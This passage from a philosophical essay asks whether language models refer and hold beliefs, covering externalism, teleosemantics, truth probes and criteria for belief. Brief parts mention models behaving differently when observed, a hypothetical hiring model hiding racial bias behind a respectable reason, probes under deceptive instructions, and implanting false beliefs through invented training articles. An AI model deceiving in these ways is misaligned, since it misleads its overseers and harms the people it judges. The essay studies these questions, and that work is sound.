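Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything, and they address only the first question. The name "Peano" on a printed page, for example, refers to Peano, but the page has no beliefs about him. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, whose work Mandelkern and Linzen discuss, ask whether language models are more like libraries, which hold books full of words that refer, or like librarians, who can believe what is written in those books.

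Inherited reference on its own can therefore make duplicates' sentences differ in meaning without making their beliefs differ. To show that their beliefs differ too, we need to identify a state inside the model that functions as a belief, guiding its answers and combining with other states in inferences. We also need a reason to think that this state gets its content from the word's history.

We take both for granted with Luke, because a person who picks up a name in this way normally picks up a belief too, but we have to investigate whether a model has such a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models represent the world but that belief also requires robust dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those dispositions inconclusive.

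If the state exists, it seems natural to give it the same referent as the word. It would be strange if the sentence were about one Peano while the state that produced it was about the other, or about nobody. So anyone who accepts both inherited reference and genuine belief in language models has good reason to say that the two models believe different men were left-handed.

### What a state is for

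Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which a state's content depends on the function for which it was selected. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, and the noise played no part in their survival. A heart that stops pumping still has the function of pumping. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating a dog and still be wrong when a horse triggers it.

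Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply this approach to language models. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions that an internal state must meet to be about something in the world:

- *Information.* The state stands in a suitable causal and informational relation to the thing.
- *Selection.* A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying this information.

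On one simple definition of information, a state s carries information about p if it makes p more likely, that is, if

P(p | s) > P(p).

A model trained on text can meet this condition only through the people who wrote the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't regard that as a serious obstacle. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because other people told us about it. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also treats indirect links as ordinary. It says the difficulty lies in the selection condition, since it isn't obvious how training on text could give a network functions that concern anything other than text.

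Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main answer on the later stage of training. Developers often tell the people who rank a model's answers to prefer accurate ones. Training then preserves the internal states that help the model give accurate answers, and whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is. So those states have the function of carrying information about the world. They can have this function even if the model makes many mistakes, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood.

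Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. There are usually many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. If a patient's notes record three yes-or-no facts, there are eight possible combinations. If staff have a thousand ways of writing up each one, there are 8,000 possible notes. A network can predict how the notes will continue using less capacity if it tracks the three facts than if it memorises the notes. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a network that was trained only on the moves of Othello games and came to track the board. They warn that games have strict rules and most text doesn't, so this may happen only in limited areas.

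Goldstein and Levinstein also count training as a selection process of the required kind. Teleosemanticists already accept that selection-like learning within one animal's lifetime can give a change in the brain a function, if the change lasted because it led to success. It is hard to see why a change in a network's weights couldn't acquire a function in the same way, even though training keeps adjusting a single network while natural selection works on a population of rivals that reproduce.

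### Resemblance and success

Researchers have found that the arrangement of colour words inside some language models resembles the arrangement of the colours themselves. This resemblance does not by itself show that the models represent colours, because one arrangement can resemble many others. Three dots on a sheet of paper, 3, 4 and 5 centimetres apart, match any three towns that lie 30, 40 and 50 kilometres apart, but they are a map of three particular towns only if somebody drew them as a map of those towns or uses them as one.

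*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a structural correspondence can give a model's states their content only if it plays the right role. It holds that text-based models may represent real things in this way, and that whether they do is an empirical question.

A natural suggestion is that the correspondence has to help the system succeed at something. For a trained network, the obvious standard of success is the one its training applied. The Earth model's internal map fits the rivers and seas of both planets, but only Earth's made the writers' sentences true. On this reading, the training context determines which planet the map represents.

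### Two planets, one set of marks

If people on both planets grade their model's answers for accuracy, and all the grades agree, the twin models still have the same weights. But training preserved certain states on Earth because they helped the model give true answers about H₂O, and it preserved the same states on Twin Earth because they helped the model give true answers about XYZ. On the selection theory, the states therefore seem to have different functions and different contents.

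The theory also answers Ostertag's question about oxygen. Oxygen was present wherever people were talking about water. But a state that tracked oxygen would have led the model to generate the claim that firefighters spray oxygen on burning houses, and the people marking its answers would have rejected that.

This way of ruling out oxygen doesn't rule out XYZ, because every answer that got a good mark on one planet would have got it on the other. If a state's function includes only what affected the marks, "clear liquid that people drink and use to put out fires" describes it equally well on both planets, and the duplicate models have the same content. This resembles Segal's proposal about cracks and shadows. To give the models different contents, a teleosemanticist has to count which liquid was there, as well as which of its features affected training. Many would count it, but the meaning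 of "function" doesn't require it.

Identical models can have different training contexts without a second planet like Twin Earth. Two companies in the same city could train the same network on the same text, with one asking its staff to pick the answers that are true and the other asking for the answers that the public will find convincing. Suppose both staffs happened to choose the same answers every time, and the weights came out the same. On the selection theory, a state in the first model may have the function of carrying information about facts, while its duplicate in the second has the function of tracking what convinces people.

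If both models later print the same convincing falsehood, the first has failed at what it was trained to do and the second has succeeded. This difference doesn't help predict what either model will print next, but it matters to someone deciding whether to report a fault.

### Facts, or what people write about them

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts the teleosemantic approach for the sake of argument but concludes that the internal states of a model trained only to predict text represent co-occurrence statistics, or which words turn up together. It adds that later training redirects these states towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their judgements of the model's output.

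A widely shared error illustrates the disagreement. If most of the people marking a model's answers believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training will reward the model for agreeing with them. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the resulting state may have the function of tracking facts but fail to perform it. But the marks that preserved the state followed what people believed, even when they were wrong, which counts in favour of the conference paper.

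Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that one function may serve another. Models are trained directly to predict tokens, and keeping track of the world can be a means to that, just as pumping blood is a means to staying alive. This reply works best where success depends on something other than opinion. A network that predicts legal moves has to track the state of the board correctly, whatever anyone believes about it. A model that learns to write programs may be rewarded only when the program runs. Where the only check on an answer is whether people agree with it, the conference paper's description seems more accurate.

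The conference paper's account also gives an unexpected answer about duplicates. If D is the training text, then for a model that has only learned to predict text,

content = g(W, A, D).

The Earth text and the Twin Earth text are the same string of characters, so their words occur together in the same patterns, and the two models trained on them represent the same statistics. The models' content depends on their training history, but models trained on identical texts can't differ in content, however different the liquids on Earth and Twin Earth are.

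Once people start marking answers, the models' states are about what those people believe. If Burge is right about people, the staff on Earth believe things about water and the staff on Twin Earth believe things about twater, so the models' contents will differ too. The difference would then come from the staff. An individualist about people could therefore hold this theory of language models and never have to attribute different beliefs to duplicates.

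### A network made by chance

A model's weights are a list of numbers, so a random number generator could in principle produce them. The resulting model would be a software Swampman. If each of the nine scores in the three-token model is a whole number from 0 to 3, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 possible sets, and a laptop generating sets at random would probably produce the right one within seconds. A model with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000,000 possible sets, a number with about 4.8 billion digits. Nobody will ever find that model by luck, but the thought experiment only requires that it be possible.

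The chance-made network prints whatever its trained duplicate prints. On the theory of inherited reference, its word "Peano" refers to no one, just as the ants' tracks don't, because no chain connects the word to any person. On the selection theory, its states have no functions and so aren't about anything. An individualist has to say that the chance-made network believes everything the trained model believes. So if the trained model has beliefs at all, the historical theories clearly conflict with individualism in this case.

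According to Landau and Keren, Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's internal states have no settled content at first. Those states can acquire content once he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. This makes the verdict on Swampman easier to accept, because he would lack thoughts only for a short time.

If content depends on training history, a language model that came about by chance and has fixed weights might never acquire any, because feedback from users can't stabilise anything in it. However, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that when a prompt contains worked examples, a model may in effect select the activation patterns that suit the task. A chance-made network might acquire some content this way, but would lose it when the conversation ended.

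A network might also acquire content through selection without any training. Suppose a hospital generates files of weights at random, gives each an examination in medicine and installs the only one that passes. The examination changes no weights, but the hospital now runs this file because its answers were right. If that is enough for selection, the network's states acquired their content when it passed. This single file would then be a counterexample to individualism, since it is internally the same before and after the examination but its states have content only afterwards. However, the examination probably could not give content to particular states, because the hospital chose the whole file and may not know which states produced the right answers.

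Shea's answer needs some working out for the ordinary ways in which developers make one model from another.

The two hospital copies exist because the original's weights did well in training, much as a gene exists because earlier copies of it did well. Both copies have whatever content the original had, without needing any training of their own. A file that has the same numbers by chance does not have that history.

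**Distillation.** Developers often train a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. This training directly rewards agreement with the larger model. If the larger model's outputs carry information about the world, the smaller model's states may also have the function of carrying it, though less directly. Suppose one small model learns from a trained model and another learns from a duplicate of that model generated by chance. The two small models receive the same numbers and end up with the same weights. Both were trained, but the second one's history goes back only to a random number generator. On the theory of inherited reference, only the first small model's word "Peano" refers to Peano. On the selection theory, the second has at most the function of matching another network's outputs.

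**Further training.** If developers train the chance-made network a little on questions about antibiotics, its states concerning penicillin may acquire content while its states concerning Peano still have none, even though it would answer questions about both equally well. A model trained on Earth and then on Twin Earth already has content, which the new training might replace. Burge thought that a traveller's concepts would change gradually, and the same may be true here. Engineers could count the training steps exactly, but Shea's answer, as Landau and Keren report it, gives no way to tell how many steps a change in content would take.

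### Cappelen and Dever's programme

All these theories began as accounts of people and animals, and Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think this causes much of the trouble. In their book *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they argue on externalist grounds that an AI system's words can refer. But they complain that the standard externalist accounts have "crippling anthropocentric biases", a phrase that Mandelkern and Linzen quote.

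These accounts describe how human beings happen to establish and pass on reference, by naming ceremonies or by intending to follow earlier speakers. Cappelen and Dever want to remove these human details, and Ostertag notes that one chapter attempts a "de-anthropocentrized" natural history of words that could apply to AI tools. On this approach, we determine what a system's outputs are about from its history and social setting, not from its computations. Cappelen and Dever would regard requiring a system to have an intention like Luke's as a typical example of anthropocentric bias. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that intentions are part of what meaning is, so a theory that leaves them out is no longer about meaning.

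Goldstein and Levinstein describe later work, from 2025, in which Cappelen and Dever argue directly that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. This argument would supply the step from words to beliefs. But it relies on what a system can do, and duplicates can do the same things, so any difference in their beliefs would still have to come from history or setting.

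Suppose an investigator following this programme studies a hospital network that prints a score from 1 to 10 beside each patient's name, and Mrs Ahmed has a 9. The training records might reveal what the 9 is about, but the network's weights won't. If the developers trained the network on a list of patients who later needed intensive care, the score is presumably about the risk of needing it. If they used a list of patients whose treatment cost more than a certain amount, it is about cost. Had exactly the same patients been on both lists, the two histories would have produced the same weights, so the investigator would need the records to know whether the 9 is about Mrs Ahmed's risk of needing intensive care or the cost of her treatment.

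History and social setting can also support different interpretations of the same score. The developers may have trained the network on costs, while every nurse on the ward takes a 9 to mean that a patient is very ill. If the score gets its content from the training costs, the nurses are misreading it, but if it gets its content from its use on the ward, it is about illness and is often wrong. A theory that appeals to both history and setting needs a way to decide which takes priority when they conflict.

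To explain why Mrs Ahmed got a 9 and the patient beside her a 4, the investigator has to trace the calculation, which is the same whichever list the developers used. She can't get that explanation from the records, and she can't use them to find out whether the network learned what its developers wanted. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that models have contents that don't line up with human concepts at all, because their training was so unlike anything in an animal's life. The label in the records might then be "intensive care" when the state behind the score tracks some mixture of age, ward and time of admission that nobody has a word for.

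## Laboratory experiments on models' internal states

An investigator can learn from the training records what Mrs Ahmed's 9 was supposed to measure, but she has to experiment on the network to find out what it actually tracks. Researchers who look for beliefs in language models also experiment on the models, recording their activations, comparing them across many inputs, and sometimes altering them to see how the output changes.

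Such experiments can't settle whether duplicates can differ in belief, for the same reason that questioning the two hospital copies can't. An engineer who examines the copies' activations will find the same thing in both, whether or not they share the same beliefs.

The experiments bear on whether a model contains any stable state that a belief attribution could pick out. Both sides assume that it does. An individualist who says that the two copies share a belief about penicillin assumes that each copy has such a belief, and a theory on which training gives a state its content requires that the state exist.

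### How to train a probe

To build a probe for truth, a researcher collects statements that she knows to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". She feeds them to the model one at a time and copies out the activations from one layer, usually the list of numbers at the last token. If h is that list, a simple (linear) probe computes

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·h + b)).

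Here v is a list of numbers as long as h, v·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and b is a single number. Training adjusts v and b until the probe's answers match the labels as closely as possible. Researchers call v a truth direction because moving h along v raises the probability that the probe assigns to "true". Training leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the probe never receives the sentence.

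The researcher then has to test the probe on statements that it wasn't trained on. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) describes a careful version of this, in which the researchers train probes on 5,000 statements and test them on another 5,000. They also hold back two topics at a time from training so that a probe can't succeed by memorising vocabulary.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bürger and colleagues could sort unambiguous truths from falsehoods with 94% accuracy by probing activations from layer 12 of a small model, Llama-3-8B.

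The statements are labelled by whether they are true, not by whether the model believes them, so an argument is needed to show that the probe detects what the model believes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes its probes as detecting the model's beliefs.

### Why early probes failed on "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reported that probes of a model's internal states could classify statements as true or false with impressive accuracy. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) noticed that these statements contained no negations. They tested the method on sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", using a model that the forum post *Still no lie detector for LLMs* identifies as LLaMA 30b. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is roughly chance. It fell even when the probes had received some training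 on other negated sentences. A method by Burns and colleagues, which used no labels and looked for readings that were consistent with each other, also failed on negations.

A toy model with two activations shows how this could happen.

| Statement | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" (true) | 1 | 1 |
| "Paris is in Spain" (false) | −1 | −1 |
| "Paris is not in Spain" (true) | 1 | −1 |
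| "Paris is not in France" (false) | −1 | 1 |

The first activation tracks whether the sentence is true. The second tracks whether Paris is in the place named, even when the sentence denies it. A researcher who trains only on the top two rows can't distinguish them. If her probe adds the two activations (v = (1, 1) and b = 0), it gives "Paris is in France" an 88% chance of being true and "Paris is in Spain" a 12% chance, so it looks accurate. For both negated sentences, the sum is 0 and the probe gives 50%. A probe that used only the second activation would be right about every affirmative sentence and wrong about every negated one.

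Later work found something like this in real models. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used cleaner sets of simple statements and found that the truth direction could differ between affirmative and negated statements about the same cities. Bürger and colleagues concluded that models have a general truth direction and a second one that depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. A researcher can therefore recover the general direction by training a probe on both kinds of sentence.

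The early failure was therefore specific to particular probes and didn't show that there was nothing to find. It is still a warning, because leaving "not" out of a test is an obvious omission, and less obvious ones may go unnoticed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds a limit that is harder to fix. Truth directions are reliable mainly when the model only has to recall a fact, and become unreliable when judging a statement requires working something out and storing the intermediate results. Probes on early layers also seem to pick up superficial features of the text.

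### Four criteria for a belief

How good does a probe have to be before we say it has found beliefs? Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that a representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria:

- *Accuracy.* It is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence.* Its verdicts fit together logically, and rephrasing a sentence doesn't change them.
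- *Uniformity.* It works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use.* The model uses it, in the way one uses a belief, to determine what to output.

Accuracy is required because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models do so well. But accuracy can't be the only test. We need settled facts to check a probe's accuracy, and on settled facts many other properties correlate with truth. A probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect whether a claim is "accepted by scientists" or "easy to verify online". Adding negations to the test won't separate these properties.

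We can test for coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a believer who is 70% confident that it is should be 30% confident that it isn't. Similarly, if a probe gives 0.9 for "Paris is in France" and 0.3 for "Paris is not in France", its outputs are incoherent, because the two should add up to 1. The weakness of this test is that a probe could also pass it by tracking some other property, such as what most Westerners believe, because those beliefs are also fairly coherent.

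Uniformity is partly for our benefit. If truth lay along one direction for cities and another for plants, the model might still track truth piecemeal, but a probe trained on cities wouldn't show us what the model believes about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein expect the verdict on this criterion to change as researchers learn where in a model to look.

Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by altering its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a walk in the rain. It recommends the umbrella. A researcher then pushes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is some evidence that it was using the representation. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler test. They asked a model whether a statement was true, swapped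 the activations that seemed to encode truth for those that seemed to encode falsity, and measured the change in the probabilities of "True" and "False".

A model's internal state can be readable even if the model doesn't use it. *Confidence is Not Competence* (2025), a study of three models from different companies, describes early signals of whether a model will succeed at a task. It suggests that a system could use these signals to stop early when failure is likely, but calls them "not useful for control". An engineer might want to monitor such a signal, but it would be a poor candidate for a belief by the fourth criterion.

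Three of the criteria concern what goes on inside the model, so duplicates will meet them equally well. Accuracy also depends on facts outside the model. If the two hospitals run the same probe on a thousand identical statements about patients, taken from identical notes, but the clerks at the second hospital got a third of the entries wrong, the readings will match and the probe will score far worse at the second hospital. Taken literally, the accuracy criterion would make the second copy's states less belief-like, although nothing inside it is different.

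Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this result by using only test statements that the model ought to get right, given its training, which rules out a set of botched records. They also consider requiring only that the model's verdicts be reasonable given its evidence. This would suit an individualist well, since two copies that have read the same notes are equally reasonable. They reject the requirement on practical grounds, because truth is easier to check than reasonableness and better explains success.

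### Are a model's beliefs in its heads?

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes, with controls, on two parts of the network. One was the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. The other was single attention heads, the small components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. (The title is presumably a pun.)

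A control matters here because activations contain thousands of numbers, so a classifier, or probe, trained on them can sometimes fit meaningless labels. One common check is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. If it does nearly as well on the shuffled labels, its success with the real ones is weak evidence about the model.

Large models did well on accuracy because their activations differed strongly between true and false statements. They also did well on use, because pushing the activations along the probe's direction reliably changed the models' later behavior. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across domains, as uniformity requires. The results for single attention heads were particularly encouraging.

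Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard measured it with calibrated probes and by applying probes from one dataset to another. A probe is calibrated if about 80% of the statements it rates as 80% likely to be true are true, and likewise for other probabilities. This is the weakest of the four results and perhaps the most important for belief attribution. If readings shift when a sentence is reworded or combined with another, it is unclear which belief to ascribe. We ascribe beliefs to people even though they are incoherent too, but the case of Mrs T and President McKinley suggests a limit to how incoherent a believer can be.

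The experiment supports the claim that something inside the models separates true statements from false ones and affects their output. This counts against the view that belief attributions pick out nothing inside a model. It does not follow that the models' beliefs depend only on what is inside them, because a state can be inside a model while its content depends on something outside. A footprint, for example, is in the mud, but it is Mrs Ahmed's because she trod there.

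The researchers labelled statements according to facts about the world, marking "Paris is in France" as true because of where Paris is. If scientists on Twin Earth ran the same study on their duplicate model, using statements such as "There is water in the ocean", they would give the same sentences the same labels, although their labels would record facts about XYZ. They would then train the same probe and get the same scores. The scores would therefore be the same whether the two models share all their beliefs or one has beliefs about water and the other about twater.

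Mendozza and Søgaard's conclusion is more careful than their title. They hold that the results support ascribing attitudes such as belief to language models on certain philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its causal role, just as a thing is a mousetrap because it catches mice. Such an account explains what makes the state a *belief*, but leaves open what makes it the belief *that there is water in the ocean*.

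### Black and white, or mine and yours

A researcher's choice of labels can also hide something that a model represents. The best-known example is the network that learned Othello from lists of moves. In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board. The network never received a picture of the board, so researchers used probes to test whether its activations recorded where the black and white discs were.

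Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that what a probe finds depends heavily on whether one labels the squares by colour or by whose they are. Early work by Li and colleagues relied on non-linear probes, and Nanda and colleagues later found evidence for a linear encoding.

A small calculation shows why the labels could matter so much. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let q be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Then the disc's colour (1 for black, −1 for white) is

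c = m × q.

Suppose the network stores m and q as two separate activations. A linear probe for "mine" succeeds at once, since it only has to read m. A linear probe for "black" needs weights v₁ and v₂ such that v₁m + v₂q + b is positive when m and q match and negative when they don't. The two matching cases require

v₁ + v₂ + b > 0 and −v₁ − v₂ + b > 0,

and adding these gives b > 0. The other two cases require

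v₁ − v₂ + b < 0 and −v₁ + v₂ + b < 0,

and adding these gives b < 0. No linear probe can do both. A probe that can multiply has no trouble with either label. So someone who tried only a linear probe with the labels "black" and "white" might conclude that this network had no record of the board, when it had a perfectly good one in other terms.

"Mine" is an indexical, like "here". It refers to black's discs on one turn and white's on the next. Translating it into colours requires knowing whose turn it is, which the network can work out from the list of moves, so the translation needs no further information from outside the model.

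The probe can identify the discs of whoever moved first, but not their colour. If everyone who recorded the games had played with red and green discs, the lists of moves could have been exactly the same, and so could the weights. The probe would work just as well, but the label "black" would be wrong. The discs' colour is a fact about the training context, and we supply it when we write the label.

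### Changing what a model believes

A model's beliefs might change when developers train it further, which changes its weights, or when a user gives it more text, which changes its activations. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein thought that researchers did not yet have a sophisticated way to track beliefs over time with probes, and they declined to say how stable beliefs should be while the weights are changing.

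Implanting a false belief would be a good test of a probe. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in London, but suppose developers train the hospital model further on invented articles that place the discovery in Dublin, until it answers "Dublin" when asked. They then test a truth probe that has never been trained on anything about Fleming on the sentence "Fleming discovered penicillin in Dublin".

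On ordinary test sets, the statements a capable model takes to be true are nearly the same as the ones that are true, so a probe's success doesn't show which of the two it tracks. In this case, the two differ. If the probe classes the sentence as true, it is tracking what the model takes to be true, as a probe for belief should. If it classes the sentence as false while the model still answers "Dublin", the model may have only learned to produce that answer, or the extra training may have moved the truth direction so that the old probe no longer fits.

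The other criteria would help to decide. A model that believed penicillin was discovered in Dublin should also deny that it was discovered in London, and should recommend Dublin when planning a tour for someone interested in the history of medicine. If the model gives the new answer only to questions worded like the articles, it is misleading to say that it believes the claim.

Implanting a fact changes a model's internal state, so the models before and after training aren't duplicates. An experiment could instead keep the model fixed and vary its surroundings. Suppose developers implant the false claim that the hospital pharmacy closes at nine, and the pharmacy later extends its hours to nine. The model's belief becomes true, but its content stays the same, as in the case of Alfred's apple.

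Some recent work uses further training to make a model's beliefs steadier. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, trained models so that what they seem to believe depends less on context. This made their knowledge of obscure facts about 30% less brittle. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's answers stay consistent as its input gets longer. They wrote multiple-choice questions on which any option could be correct, so that a model couldn't do badly just because it was bad at the task. Size alone didn't make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency, but the models trained this way also made more logical errors.

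The evidence from Tsujimura's group concerns models' answers, which can stay the same even when the internal state behind them changes. A researcher can check that state directly with a probe. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tests whether a probe's output for a statement changes as it should when premises are placed before the statement. It argues that if the outputs don't cohere, the probe has failed to reveal a belief or judgement.

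For degrees of confidence there is an exact standard of how a verdict should change. On the usual Bayesian view, someone who learns E and nothing stronger should move from her old probabilities P₀ to

P₁(A) = P₀(A and E) / P₀(E).

Let A be "the patient in bed 4 is allergic" and E be "a nurse will query the allergy". Suppose that before any query a probe gives A a probability of 0.9, E a probability of 0.15, and "A and E" a probability of 0.09. Once the model has read that a nurse queried the allergy, the reading for A should be 0.09/0.15 = 0.6. If it stays at 0.9, the model has in effect failed to take the query into account. The test relies on the probe's readings for combined sentences, which tend to be the least coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein add that philosophers disagree about whether believers have to meet any standard of this kind.

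If a probe trained on single sentences starts to give odd readings fifty exchanges into a conversation, the model's verdicts may have changed, or the model may now encode the same verdicts along a different direction. To find out which, a researcher could train a second probe on statements placed late in long conversations. If the second probe recovers the old verdicts, the beliefs are the same and only their encoding has changed.

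Instructions can also make a probe's readings misleading. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* compares neutral instructions with instructions to be truthful or to deceive, using activations from the last token before the model prints "True" or "False". Those activations may already encode the answer, so if an instruction to lie reversed a probe's reading, the probe might be tracking the coming word. A reading that stayed the same while the answer changed would be better evidence of a belief.

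Many sentences, such as "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street", are neither plainly true nor plainly false. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from sixteen models to separate true statements from the rest. They then changed the labels of such in-between sentences and measured how far the boundary between the two groups moved, leaving the models and their activations unchanged.

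| Study | What varied |
|---|---|
| Levinstein and Herrmann | The prompt, by adding negated statements |
| *Truth-value judgment in language models* | The prompt, by adding premises |
| *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* | The prompt, by changing the instructions |
| Tsujimura and colleagues | The prompt, by extending the text, and the weights, by comparing models |
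| Marks and Tegmark | The activations, by editing them |
| Mendozza and Søgaard | The activations, by pushing them along the probe's direction |
| Xu and colleagues | The weights, by further training |
| Dies and colleagues | The researchers' labels |

No entry in the right-hand column describes a change of surroundings with the internal state held fixed. Dies and colleagues did hold the internal state fixed, but they changed the researcher's definition of truth, so their study is closer to a change in the ascriber's situation, like that of the nurse who mentions Mrs Ahmed to one listener and bed 4 to another.

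### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede think probes are the wrong place to start. They object mainly that a state could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria without being a belief.

The rival they consider is acceptance, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not you believe it. A doctor who thinks a patient probably isn't allergic to penicillin may still treat her as allergic, because a mistake could kill her. While the doctor writes the prescription, her acceptance does much of what a belief would do. It guides what she writes, it has to fit with the other things she accepts, and she could accept claims about any other subject in the same way.

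Beliefs respond to evidence and should stay the same from one setting to another, whereas acceptances also respond to what is at stake. If someone asked the same doctor to bet a pound on whether the patient was really allergic, she would bet against it. A probe trained on a list of true and false statements can't detect this difference, because nothing is at stake in any of them.

Friedman and Duede raise the same problem about beliefs that are split by context. Some philosophers think that a person can have different beliefs available for different tasks. For example, someone may be able to dial a colleague's number without hesitation but be unable to recite it. A model might likewise have one verdict available when it answers quiz questions and another when it summarises a letter, and a probe trained on quiz questions would miss the second.

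They propose studying what models do in many settings before looking for mechanisms. They draw on an argument from neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, who discuss fish that sense their surroundings with a weak electric field. Scientists had studied how the fish responded to electrical signals that covered the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that such signals came mostly from other fish, while prey produced signals that reached only a small part of the body. When they tested these localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

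For language models, Friedman and Duede would vary the weights and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools a model can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. They call these parts of the model's ecological context, but this differs from the "context" that divides individualists from their opponents, because changing any of these parts changes the weights or the text the model receives, or will do so once a tool returns something. Behavioural tests across such settings could show whether a model believes or merely accepts that a patient is allergic, but they would give the same results for any two models that were duplicates throughout.

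### Why look inside at all

Behaviour is a poor guide to what a language model believes, and this is the best reason for using probes. We can find out what a person believes by offering her bets, since she wants the money. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't collect its winnings and might not care about them. Asking the model directly isn't much better. Its training rewarded answers that people liked, so its report of its beliefs may be another such answer. Levinstein and Herrmann also noted in 2023 that anything we type to reassure a model becomes part of the text it is responding to.

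Behaviour can also hide what a model has worked out. *Understanding Large Language Models* infers from the success of probes that a model that gives a wrong answer may still have distinguished truth from falsehood in its early or middle layers. Someone who went only by the answer would say that the model had a false belief. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model conducting job interviews could reject a candidate because of her race but give a respectable reason, and its outputs might look the same as an honest interviewer's.

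Friedman and Duede can answer that one interview is a narrow test, and that a prejudiced interviewer would show its prejudice over enough candidates. It often would, but they also acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. More tests may then only produce more good behaviour.

Their point about acceptance still holds, but it is a criticism of the datasets researchers have used so far. They say that designing a suitable dataset would be a research task in its own right. An engineer could vary the stakes and read the activations at the same time. She could give the hospital model the same inconclusive notes about an allergy in two prompts, one asking whether to prescribe penicillin and the other asking it to fill in a practice form that nobody will use. If the model advises against penicillin in the first case and leaves the allergy box blank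 in the second, its behaviour alone won't show whether its belief changed or it only became more careful. If the probe's reading is the same in both cases, and changes when she adds a test result to the notes, she has good reason to call the state a belief. If the reading rises and falls with the stakes, acceptance is the better description.

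## The same model in different surroundings

None of the laboratory experiments changed a model's surroundings while keeping its internal state fixed. Everyday use of language models comes close to this, because developers usually stop changing a model's weights when they release it, and people may then run it for years.

### The prime minister in June

Suppose developers train a model on text that ends in December 2023. The model has no search tool, nothing in its prompt gives the date, and it always picks the most probable token. On 1 June 2024, a user asks it, "Who is the current prime minister of the United Kingdom?" and it prints "Rishi Sunak". On 1 June 2025, she asks again. The weights and the prompt are the same, so the model goes through the same states and prints the same name. But Keir Starmer had replaced Sunak on 5 July 2024, so the answer was true the first time and false the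 second.

Like the two hospital copies, the two runs are internal duplicates with the same training context. Whether the answers differ in content depends on which time "current" picks out:

| "Current" picks out | Answer on 1 June 2024 | Answer on 1 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The day of use | Sunak is prime minister on 1 June 2024 (true) | Sunak is prime minister on 1 June 2025 (false) |
| The end of the training text | Sunak is prime minister in December 2023 (true) | Sunak is prime minister in December 2023 (true) |

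If "current" refers to the end of the training text, the two answers have the same content and are both true. If it refers to the day of use, their contents differ, but only in the way that thoughts about "here" or "bed 4" differ. An individualist can say that both runs share one content whose truth depends on the date, much as the truth of the diagonal in the table of three worlds depended on the world.

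In ordinary language, "current" and "now" can refer either to when the words were produced or to when someone reads or hears them. A 2023 newspaper that calls Sunak the current prime minister is still right about its own date when someone reads it in 2025. A recorded message that the pharmacy is now closed is about the time of the call, whenever it was recorded. The model's answer seems more like the recorded message, because the user wanted to know who was prime minister on the day she asked, and the program produced its answer in response to her. In 2025 she could fairly complain that the answer was wrong, unlike someone reading an old newspaper.

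The training text also has no single date. It may contain thousands of sentences about "the current prime minister", written over several decades, and each writer meant whoever was prime minister at the time. Someone who thinks the training text fixes what "current" means has to choose one of those dates or the date the developers stopped collecting text, which none of the writers had in mind.

### Which year a model takes it to be

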